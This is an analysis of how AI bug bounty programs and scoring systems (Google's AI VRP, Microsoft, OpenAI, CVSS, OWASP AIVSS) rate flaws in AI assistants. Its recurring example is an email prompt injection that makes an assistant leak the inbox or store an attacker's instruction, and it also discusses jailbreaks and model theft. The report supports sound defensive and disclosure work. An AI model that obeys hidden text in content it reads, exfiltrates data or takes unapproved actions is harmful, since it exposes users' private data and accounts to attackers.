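Google moved AI flaws into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) on 6 October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google staff admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" and that hackers had been confused about how Google handled AI-related abuse. The new program covers reports where interaction with a language model or another generative AI system is integral to the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

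By then Google had paid hackers more than $430,000 for AI flaws. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, hackers filed over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That event probably accounted for much of the total. If so, the ordinary program had paid out very little in two years.

The new program has eight categories of harm, numbered S1 and S2 and then A1 to A6. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* give these maximum rewards for the five most valuable:

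| Category | What the attack does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting, convincing web content on a Google-branded site, where it can deceive other users | $5,000 |
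| Model theft | Extracts a confidential model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Lastingly manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |

The other three cover bypassing access controls, using server features without authorisation, and persistently denying service to other users. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) reports that the smallest cash reward is $100, for denial of service in a middle-tier product.

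Google divides its products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. Most other products with AI features are in the third tier. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of rogue actions in flagship products and up to $15,000 in standard ones. For reports of data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in both of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the third.

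Google can then multiply the reward for a particularly good or novel report, which can raise the top payment from $20,000 to $30,000. A single panel now reviews all reports and pays the highest amount available under either the security or the abuse categories, so a hacker should not lose money by filing a security flaw as an abuse issue.

Press coverage of the launch listed prompt injection among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks, which Google regards as content issues. The exclusion applies to prompt injection as a finding in itself, and Google still pays for harm that an injection causes, as in the email example. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a 2026 presentation at the DEF CON hacker conference, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo of Google list data exfiltration and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection among the program's targets.

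Google made larger changes to its other programs in 2026. Its open-source program stopped accepting product vulnerability reports after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Its main program, the Google & Alphabet VRP, will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Google's *Expanding Transparency* does not mention the AI program. Extending the publication rule to the AI program would give hackers useful precedents for data exfiltration but few or none for context manipulation, because a $5,000 award would reach only $7,500 even with the full multiplier.

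Microsoft and Google both rate flaws by harm, but they differ on how much a company's trade secrets matter relative to its users' data. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model Critical, the same as a prompt injection that steals a user's data without a click, and lists both at $8,000. Google pays up to $5,000 for model theft, a third of what it pays for exfiltrating sensitive data.

### The email example on both scales

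Suppose Microsoft's Copilot had the flaw in the email example. The hidden text exposes another user's data, so the flaw is at least Important. Whether it is Critical depends on what counts as user interaction. The victim never opens a link or approves anything, but the attack starts only when they ask the assistant what email came in that morning.

The hacker could argue that asking an email assistant a question is ordinary use of the product, not interaction with the attack. Microsoft could reply that a question is still an action by the user. The hacker has the better argument if Microsoft considers user interaction in order to estimate how many people an attack will affect, since most users of an email assistant will eventually ask about their email. But Microsoft's definition gives only "zero click" and "one or more clicks" as examples, and neither clearly describes a typed question.

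Microsoft would pay $8,000 for the flaw as inference manipulation if it rated the flaw Critical, and $4,000 if it rated it Important. If Microsoft also accepted the flaw as information disclosure, those amounts would rise to $12,000 and $6,000. The same complete report could therefore earn from $4,000 to $12,000, even if everyone agreed on what happened to the victim.

Google's rating is easier to predict because its examples of qualifying flaws include almost exactly this attack. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes a "data exfiltration prompt injection" that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. In Gmail, a flagship product, that would earn up to $15,000, or $22,500 with the full multiplier. A hacker might argue for a rogue action, worth up to $20,000, because the assistant also sent a message from the victim's account.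 That case seems weaker than another of Google's examples, in which an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door.

The label affects the reward much more when the hacker has demonstrated less. Suppose the hidden text makes the assistant save a lasting instruction to include the attacker's address in future replies. This manipulates the victim's AI environment, so it would probably count as context manipulation and earn up to $5,000. If the hacker also shows that the saved instruction makes the assistant send private mail to that address, the report counts as data exfiltration and the maximum triples. In both reports, the underlying weakness is that the assistant obeys text from a stranger.

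The single panel can correct a hacker who chooses the wrong category, but it can only reward harm that it accepts as proven. If a hacker stops after saving the instruction, they might call the result data exfiltration because a leak is the obvious next step, while the panel might call it context manipulation because no data has leaked. Both labels accurately describe part of the attack, but the choice between them changes the reward by $10,000.

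### Proving harm without causing it

The hacker must prove that a flaw harms other users, and may not be able to do so without harming someone. Google tells participants in its abuse program to target only their own accounts and never to try to access anyone else's data. Microsoft also wants hackers to use test accounts, with "MSOBB" in the name where possible so that its staff can recognise them.

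In the email example, the hacker can easily demonstrate the leak with two test accounts, without involving anyone else's data, and the owner can see that a real customer would be equally exposed. Most indirect injections that steal data or misuse an account can probably be tested this way.

Leaks of training data are harder to prove without invading someone's privacy. A hacker who gets a model to print what looks like a private medical letter has to show that it is real, because models also invent convincing text. Checking might mean searching for the patient, whose letter the hacker has already seen. A flaw that reveals random users' questions poses a similar problem, since the hacker can't ensure that only a test account's questions appear. Google's 2023 standard for model theft required extracting a confidential model's exact design or weights, so a hacker with a promising method had to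 carry out the theft to qualify.

In *Training Data Vomit* (2026), a hacker reported that a prompt of 1.5 million characters had made Gemini reveal proprietary code and raw training logs. Google closed the report as intended behaviour, saying it presented no clear attack scenario. The hacker considered the flaw plainly severe, but the account is one-sided, and text that resembles a training log does not prove a leak. Google's staff could check the output against the real training data much more easily than an outsider could.

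Hackers also can't see some of the facts that determine severity. Under Microsoft's classification, finding out whether a record was in the training data is rated Moderate if the data is confidential and Low if it is general or public. The Copilot program pays $1,000 for the Moderate finding and nothing for the Low one, and Microsoft decides how to classify its own data. Two hackers could do equally good work on two models and get different ratings for reasons neither could have discovered beforehand.

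In *What is an abuse risk?*, Google asks hackers to think through how an attack would unfold and what damage it would do. It says that reports without a clear victim or abuse scenario are mostly out of scope. It counts an abuse risk as significant only if attackers could repeat it on a large scale or if it affects privacy.

Being strict is practical because a working demonstration lets a reviewer check the central claim without having to judge a long argument about what might happen. Google says it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long, because hackers now use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. Feng and colleagues found that hackers routinely describe more harm than they have shown, which makes long, speculative reports even harder to trust.

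An owner has good reason to require evidence, but not to require the hacker to complete every attack. The owner could accept a demonstration on one harmless record, then use its own access to check whether the same method reveals confidential ones. This would take some staff time but avoid giving hackers a financial reason to collect private data.

### What an early-stage weakness earns

Rating by demonstrated harm also gives little credit for finding a weakness before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a hacker finds that hidden text can control the wording of an assistant's email summaries, while the assistant cannot send messages or save instructions. The hacker can show a strange summary but no stolen data, and probably earns nothing. Six months later the owner lets the assistant send mail, and another hacker uses the same weakness to steal an inbox. The second report could be worth $15,000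 under Google's table, although the first could have prevented the flaw.

The second hacker might also earn nothing, because Google does not reward issues it already knows about. Microsoft also warns that it typically does not pay for types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad safeguards. The owner would then have learned of a serious weakness without paying either hacker. Hackers who understand this have a reason to withhold early findings until they can turn them into a complete attack, so the owner learns of the weakness later than it could have.

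Google says it reads replies to reports even after closing them, so a hacker can return with better evidence. Microsoft may publicly acknowledge a hacker whose report leads to a fix but doesn't qualify for a bounty, and it may still give an award under its standard policy for a report that falls outside the Copilot program. These safeguards are useful, but public credit is a poor substitute for several thousand dollars, and a hacker can't plan around an uncertain award.

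A stronger defence is that owners can't afford to pay for every successful injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that engineers "solve" and move on from. If so, a program that paid for each new wording would have to keep buying reports indefinitely, and engineers would learn nothing new from many of them. Paying according to harm directs hackers towards the points where a successful injection reaches private data or a powerful tool. Engineers can often protect those points even if they can't stop the model from following hidden text, for instance by requiring the user to confirm before the assistant sends a message.

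This argument works well against paying for the hundredth rewording of a known attack. It is less convincing for a new weakness in the surrounding system, such as a way of getting a stranger's text into the assistant's saved instructions, because engineers can fix that weakness and may prevent many later attacks by doing so. Google partly addresses this with its context manipulation category, which offers up to $5,000 for a lasting injection even before anyone has used it to steal data. An injection that lasts for only one conversation earns no comparable reward until the hacker finds a harmful use for it.

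## Calculating a score with extra factors for AI agents

When a panel rates a flaw by its harm, the hacker may not learn how the panel reached its rating. Some security engineers prefer to calculate severity from a fixed list of questions, with a published weight for each answer. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and two people who disagree can see where their answers differ. CVSS has long worked this way for ordinary software. OWASP now argues that CVSS needs additional questions for AI agents, because an agent can carry out an attacker's instructions without waiting for a person.

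### The email example in CVSS 3.1

Suppose the attack exposes the contents of the inbox and the rater counts no other damage. One reasonable set of answers in CVSS 3.1 is:

| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker reach the flaw from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
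| Does another person have to act? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the damage cross into a separate authority (scope)? | No | Decides which formula applies |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The rater first calculates the impact, which is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 when there is only one kind of loss. The ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The two add up to 7.48, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 7.5.

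As on Microsoft's scale, the two sides could disagree about whether the victim's question to the assistant counts as an action. If it does, the weight for user interaction falls from 0.85 to 0.62, the ease of attack falls to 2.84, and the total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5. If the assistant summarises new mail without being asked, nobody has to act and the score stays at 7.5.

The hacker could also argue that the scope changes, because the flaw is in the assistant but the loss is in the mailbox, which has its own access controls. The owner could reply that both belong to one product and share one login. If the scope does change, the impact becomes 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.99. The rater adds the 3.89 for ease of attack and multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives 8.51, or 8.6 after rounding up.

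| Answers that differ from the first table | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | High |
| The user has to act | 6.5 | Medium |
| The scope changes | 8.6 | High |
| The user has to act and the scope changes | 7.4 | High |
| The attack is complex, because it works only one time in five | 5.9 | Medium |

On GitLab's 2019 scale, whether the attack requires user interaction changes the reward by $7,000, because it determines whether the severity is Medium or High. Scope affects the reward only if user interaction is required, in which case a changed scope raises the score from 6.5 to 7.4, from Medium to High.

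Calculating a score has narrowed the disagreement without resolving it. The two sides now disagree about whether a question to an assistant counts as an action, rather than how alarming the report sounds.

### What CVSS 4.0 improves

CVSS 4.0, which FIRST published in November 2023, has three values for user interaction: none, passive and active. Passive means the victim only uses the product normally, while active means the victim takes a deliberate step, such as dismissing a warning. Asking an AI agent about the morning's mail fits passive well, but Microsoft's "zero click" test has no such middle value.

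Version 4.0 also has a question about attack requirements. It covers conditions outside the attacker's control, including those that may force the attacker to try several times, so it suits an injection that works one time in five. But the answer is only yes or no, so an attack that works every other time gets the same answer as one that works once in a thousand attempts.

The email example scores 7.1 with passive interaction, no attack requirements and a high loss of confidentiality. If the rater counts the low success rate as an attack requirement, the score drops into the Medium band.

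In CVSS version 4.0, the rater no longer answers the scope question and instead records harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately. This is more informative, but the rater still has to decide whether the assistant and the mailbox are one system, which is as debatable as before. Treating them as separate raises the score in version 3.1, but in version 4.0, moving the same loss from the vulnerable system to another system lowers it. The hacker, who benefits from a higher score, now has reason to argue that they are one system, and the owner has reason to argue that they are separate.

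Version 4.0 scores are also harder to check by hand, because each answer no longer has a simple weight. Experts scored groups of similar answers, and the calculator looks up the flaw's group and lowers the score if the flaw is milder than the worst one in that group. Anyone can reproduce the result with the calculator.

### A test of older scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing systems can distinguish between attacks on LLMs. They collected 56 attacks, eight in each of seven groups, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They scored each attack under four systems:

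- CVSS.
- DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- OWASP Risk Rating, an older OWASP method that combines likelihood and impact.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a set of decision trees that produce a priority instead of a number.

Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) scored the 56 attacks. The researchers averaged the three ratings for each factor and reviewed the reasoning. For DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating, they measured variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are categories, they used entropy, which is zero if all the attacks get the same answer and rises as the answers spread out.

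Mansour Bahar and Wazan found little variation across attacks, especially in factors with a fixed set of answers, such as those in CVSS. More general factors distinguished between attacks better. They conclude that LLMs need their own, more flexible metrics.

A question whose answers vary little is of little use for ranking, but the answers may still be correct. For example, most attacks on a public chatbot do come over the network. Averaging three ratings also pulls scores towards the middle, which may have removed some of the variation.

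A bigger limitation is that the 56 attacks are mostly techniques from research papers, not flaws in particular products. The loss of confidentiality from a prompt injection depends on what the model can read and where it can send that data. CVSS scores for the same techniques might have varied much more across a range of products.

The AI raters' reliability is also uncertain. The researchers compared the raters' answers with the official ratings of nine older software flaws. The CVSS answers matched completely for seven flaws, but the SSVC answers matched for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings. The official ratings were public, so the AI raters may have seen them in training.

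### OWASP's agent factors

OWASP has since developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adds questions about agents to CVSS. It released version 0.5 in July 2025. Version 0.8 followed on 19 March 2026, according to the project's lead author, Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), but version 0.8 still appears to be the newest.

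Huang argues in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that older scoring systems work poorly for agents because they were designed for conventional software. OWASP gives the example of a flaw, scored 8.0 in CVSS, that lets an attacker query a database. It considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, even though the technical mistake is the same.

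Version 0.8 has ten factors, each a characteristic of the agent. The rater scores a factor 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The last two columns show the scores for two versions of the email example: an assistant that can only read mail and answer questions, and an agent that can also send and delete mail.

| Factor | What scores 0 | What scores 1 | Reads only | Sends and deletes |
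|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language directly drives actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Highly variable, with weak safeguards | 1 | 1 |
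| Opacity | Fully traceable decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or run code it writes | 0 | 0 |
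| **Total** | | | **3.0** | **5.0** |

These ratings assume that both products have partial logs and remember only the current session. Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, a rater might give the agent 1 for tools because deleting mail is a powerful action.

### The formula in version 0.8

OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift, which it calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

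AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The agent factors therefore fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. Raters round the result to the nearest tenth and use the same severity bands as CVSS. They are not allowed to enter CVSS 3.1 scores, including those above.

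If the assistant can only read, the hidden text can distort its summary but can't send anything to the attacker. CVSS 4.0 gives this a score of 5.3, because the loss of integrity is low and there is no other harm. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 1.37, so the AIVSS score is 6.7, which is still Medium.

The agent could leak the inbox and then empty it. Version 0.5 describes a similar attack, in which an injected email makes an agent reply with sensitive information and then delete the attacker's message. CVSS 4.0 gives 8.7 for high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.63, so the AIVSS score is 9.3, which moves the flaw from High to Critical. That would double the reward on GitLab's scale.

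Most of the difference between the two products was already in the CVSS scores. The ability to send and delete adds 3.4 points in CVSS but only 2.6 in AIVSS, because the formula raises the scores of the mildest flaws the most. Disputes about the factors also affect the scores of mild flaws more. If the read-only assistant had long-term memory and untraceable decisions, its factor total would be 4.0 and its score 7.1, which would make a misleading summary High. For the agent, any factor total of 2.5 or more gives a Critical rating.

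### How the formula changed

In version 0.5, OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor total, then multiplied the average by the threat multiplier:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + factor total) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

OWASP said it chose this equal weighting deliberately, on the principle that the technical flaw and the agent around it matter equally. The weighting also meant that a low factor total could lower a severe flaw's score. With the same inputs as before, the agent that can send and delete would score 6.6 (Medium), although its CVSS score alone is High.

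OWASP also replaced one factor, goal-driven planning, with reliance on ordinary language, and added the mitigation factor. It changed many of its own ratings as well. Both documents include a worked example for each of ten core risks, and the results differ greatly:

| Worked example | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of tools | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 7.6 | 9.7 |
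| Exploiting the coordination of agents | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Impersonation | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Unsafe interaction with critical systems | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Manipulated memory | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Compromised supply chain | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceable actions | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Manipulated goals | 3.0 | 7.1 |

None of the ten was Critical in version 0.5. Seven are Critical in version 0.8, and the other three are High.

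The supply chain example shows that the formula is only part of the reason. In both versions, an attacker plants code in a software library and takes over the machine when the agent starts. Version 0.5 gives the agent factors a total of 1.0. It explains that this is a traditional software flaw, that the agent is merely the victim, and that the low total correctly moderates the high CVSS score. Version 0.8 gives the factors a total of 6.5 for essentially the same attack. The higher total is defensible if the factors describe the agent in general, and the lower one if they describe the agent's contribution to this flaw. OWASP's definitions suggest that the factors describe the agent in general, but in several examples OWASP scores a factor 0 because it is not "relevant" to the scenario.

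The new formula also makes scores more alike. Across the ten examples in version 0.8, the coefficient of variation is 31% for the CVSS scores and 9% for the final AIVSS scores. In version 0.5, it was 25% for the final scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan criticised older systems for this kind of uniformity. The ten examples don't suggest that AIVSS separates agent flaws better than CVSS does, though they are not a representative sample because OWASP chose them as core risks.

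### Whether the weights rest on data

The weights rest mainly on expert judgement. OWASP says its team set the factor ratings in version 0.5 through threat modelling. Version 0.8 describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a "provisional anchor" that the designers agreed on and intend to calibrate with data from organisations that use the system. The ten agent factors count equally, but neither document includes data showing that, for example, opacity raises expected losses as much as autonomy does. A code repository for a proposal with the same name, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, uses a different formula, with weights of 0.25 for basic metrics, 0.45 for AI-specific metrics and 0.30 for impact.

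In December 2025, OWASP asked its expert contributors to rank the ten core risks. They put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulated goals. But the example for manipulated goals has the lowest score of the ten worked examples in version 0.8, while the one for cascading failures scores 9.4 even though the experts ranked that risk near the bottom. The rankings and scores measure slightly different things, because the survey asked about whole categories and each worked example is one scenario. Even so, the survey is weak support for the formula. OWASP presents the survey as one piece of evidence among many and says it does not replace the scoring method.

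The example that best supports the need for extra factors also relies on a questionable CVSS score. In it, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal through conversation, and the flaw scores only 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. OWASP recorded active user interaction because the attacker has to take part in the conversation, but that CVSS metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to act, the flaw scores 6.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.6 under AIVSS, so CVSS underrates it much less than the example suggests.

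OWASP acknowledges some limits of its scores. It warns that they are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws, but the distance between 5 and 6 need not equal the distance between 9 and 10. It tells raters not to average scores across flaws and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. This is sensible advice for reading a score, but the formula adds and multiplies ratings as if the distances between them were meaningful. OWASP says it received over 1,000 public comments on version 0.5, and it invites more, so the weights may well change again.

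### Counting the same risk twice

The formula can count one risk twice. OWASP tells raters to base the CVSS score for harm to other systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools and its connections to other agents. Raters then score tools and multiple agents again as separate factors. In the worked example on tool misuse, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises both the CVSS score and the factor total.

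OWASP reasons that an agent's abilities multiply the damage from a technical flaw instead of forming a separate risk. The formula limits this effect because the uplift can only fill the gap between the CVSS score and 10. For the tool misuse example, which has a CVSS score of 9.4, all ten factors together could add less than 0.6. They can add much more to the score of a mild flaw, where the gap is large.

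A rater can also count a safeguard twice. Suppose the email agent has to ask the user before it sends or deletes anything. The rater should lower autonomy from 1 to 0, which reduces the score from 9.3 to 9.2. But the confirmation is also a mitigation, and the score falls to 7.6 if the rater calls it partial or to 6.2 if the rater calls it strong. The flaw can therefore be rated Critical, High or Medium, depending on where the rater records the safeguard and how well it has been tested.

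OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor to which agent risk is added, but the mitigation factor reduces the whole sum, including the CVSS score. A flaw with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7, however much harm it does if the safeguard fails. A hacker who has bypassed the safeguard should therefore insist on a mitigation factor of 1.00.

### A decision tree for priorities

To complement the score, OWASP is also working on a decision tree, based on SSVC, for deciding when to act on a flaw given its severity. A draft is on the website of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the handling of software flaws. The draft, *AIVSS*, sorts flaws into four priorities: defer, scheduled (repair in the normal cycle), out-of-cycle (repair sooner) and immediate. Its introduction is still a placeholder.

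The owner answers three questions:

- Is there a public method of attack, or are attackers already using one?
- Is the agent a "copilot" under close human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy?
- Would the damage be contained, significant or critical for the organisation?

Prompt injection is a well-known method, so the email example probably counts as having a public method of attack even if the hacker has told only the owner about the flaw. Damage limited to one user's data counts as contained. The read-only assistant is a copilot and the agent that can send and delete is probably a specialist, but both flaws are rated scheduled, whereas AIVSS puts them two severity bands apart. If the owner considers that attackers could repeat the attack across many customers and rates the damage significant, the agent's flaw becomes out-of-cycle while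 the assistant's stays scheduled.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* derives the type of agent from its power to act, its exposure to changing surroundings and its predictability. This can give strange results. An isolated email agent that acts with little supervision is classed as a specialist if its behaviour is only partly traceable, but as a prime mover if its behaviour is opaque. CERT/CC defines a prime mover as an agent that can direct other systems and interact with critical infrastructure, and opaque behaviour doesn't give an email agent those abilities.

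### Use in bounty programs

None of the bounty programs described so far bases its payouts on AIVSS scores. OWASP presents AIVSS mainly as a tool for a company's own risk assessments and release decisions, and recommends that security staff, the agent's developers and others contribute to a rating. A hacker could rarely complete a rating alone, because outsiders usually can't see an agent's logs, know whether it keeps long-term memory or judge how well the owner has tested its safeguards. The owner would have to supply this information after receiving the report, when it has a financial interest in a low score.

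An owner could avoid much of this problem by publishing each product's factor ratings in advance. CERT/CC already recommends assessing the type of agent for a whole system, and reviewing it after major updates, instead of reassessing it for every flaw. Hackers would then calculate only the CVSS score and look up the rest, much as they can look up a product's tier at Google. The owner would also need a new reward table. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS scores, and applying the old rewards to the new scores would mean paying more for many of the same flaws.

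## Judging jailbreaks and harmful output separately

CVSS and AIVSS scores depend on what an attacker can read, alter or disrupt, and Microsoft's and Google's ratings depend mostly on harm to other users. A jailbreak may involve none of these. A user who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has not broken into anything or seen anyone else's data, but someone may later use the instructions to hurt people. Some program owners and bounty platforms therefore judge harmful output under separate rules.

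### Why security scales fit harmful output badly

A flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability scores 0 under CVSS 3.1, regardless of its other metrics. A hacker could argue that a jailbroken chatbot has lost some integrity because its output is no longer what the owner intended. With a low loss of integrity and an easy attack over the network, the score is 6.42 × 0.22 + 3.89 = 5.30, which is Medium. But the same argument could be made about a chatbot that swears. CVSS has no metric for what the text says, so weapon instructions and a swear word would get the same score, either 0 or 5.3.

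Security scales also don't account for what the attacker could have done without the model. This hardly matters for a stolen inbox, since the victim loses just as much if the thief had another way in, but it is very important for dangerous information. A chatbot that repeats information found in library books adds little to the danger, while one that corrects an expert's mistakes may add a lot.

Intigriti, a bounty platform, uses CVSS for security flaws and a separate table for harmful output. Barlow (2026) explains the division in *Beyond CVSS* with two chatbots. One looks up another customer's order without permission, which is a loss of confidentiality that CVSS can score. The other produces hateful language on demand, without involving any tool or data. The damage depends on where the text appears, and would be much worse in the marketing for a children's book than on an internal company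 page.

Intigriti draws up the table with each customer. Severity depends on the type of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's worst case. Barlow argues that owners should reward a harmful and repeatable result even if the jailbreak was crude, and should not pay extra for a clever jailbreak that produces nothing the customer cares about.

This makes sense for a company deciding what to repair first, and a hacker can still predict the reward if the company publishes its table. But Intigriti sells this service, and the table rates harm from the customer's point of view. A company that mainly fears bad publicity could rate an embarrassing joke above accurate advice on making a poison. Two companies can also rate the same output differently without either making a mistake, so a hacker can't use one program's rating as a precedent in another.

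### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which covers the year from October 2023, gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, so their impact on users is hard to assess. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case preventing them all may be impossible.

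The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is convincing for rude or silly output, which only the person who asked for it will see. It is much weaker for weapon instructions, because the potential victims are outside the session. Google itself says that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that it works on reducing them.

It is hard to decide which jailbreaks are duplicates, as it is with differently worded prompt injections. Google could treat two jailbreaks as duplicates if one fix stops both, but retraining a model may stop dozens of unrelated jailbreaks at once, and under that rule only one of the people who found them would be paid.

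FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran the same attacks against four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest, Grok 4.5 and Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So good safeguards can make jailbreaks much harder to find, but they don't eliminate them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) Even an unlimited supply of jailbreaks would be a better reason to pay for only a few than to pay for none.

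Google also had trouble reproducing AI flaws in general, because the same prompt can give different answers, closely related models can respond differently, and a flaw can disappear and return as a model's training changes. Still, about one in six of the 140 or so AI reports Google received in the first year led to a repair or safeguard, similar to the rate for its other reports. Google paid just over $50,000 for the AI reports.

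At the end of that year Google planned to give selected hackers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. It has not since opened its bounty to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google now considers a disclosure program the wrong solution because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. They dispute Google's view of disclosure programs, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they could flag an answer but could not describe the jailbreak that produced it.

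### Microsoft's categories without severities

Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content but does not rate their severity. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, using 11 categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm
- false or misleading information
- false information about elections
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- incitement to violence
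- offensive language
- unfair treatment of particular groups
- help with other harmful or illegal activities
- child sexual exploitation, which hackers must report through a different channel

Microsoft also considers how detailed the model's answer was, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. For weapons, the output has to contain information that is not readily available to the public. For other harmful activities, it has to significantly reduce the effort, expertise or resources that someone would need. Both conditions compare the output with what someone could find or do without the model, which CVSS does not do.

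Microsoft defines unfairness by its results, such as a worse quality of service for one group, which a hacker can measure from outside. This improves on Bugcrowd's definitions of bias, most of which depend on causes that only the developer can see. Microsoft's category for false information is harder to apply because it requires an intent to deceive or manipulate. A model that invents a statistic has no obvious intent, and the hacker who prompted it was only testing.

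Because the categories have no severity ratings, Microsoft doesn't have to decide whether, for example, a racist joke is worse than bad advice about an election. Microsoft describes the area as still emerging and says reports will help it develop its standards, so it may add ratings later. For now, engineers can't use the categories to decide which of two accepted reports to handle first, and hackers can't use them to predict a reward, since Microsoft's Copilot rewards depend on severity.

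### Paying for abuse but not for most jailbreaks

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers flaws that could cause real harm but may not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, models that reveal proprietary information about their reasoning, and ways of evading account bans. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the highest reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it.

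OpenAI excludes, for example, jailbreaks that make a model rude or have it produce information anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and a specific step would fix it.

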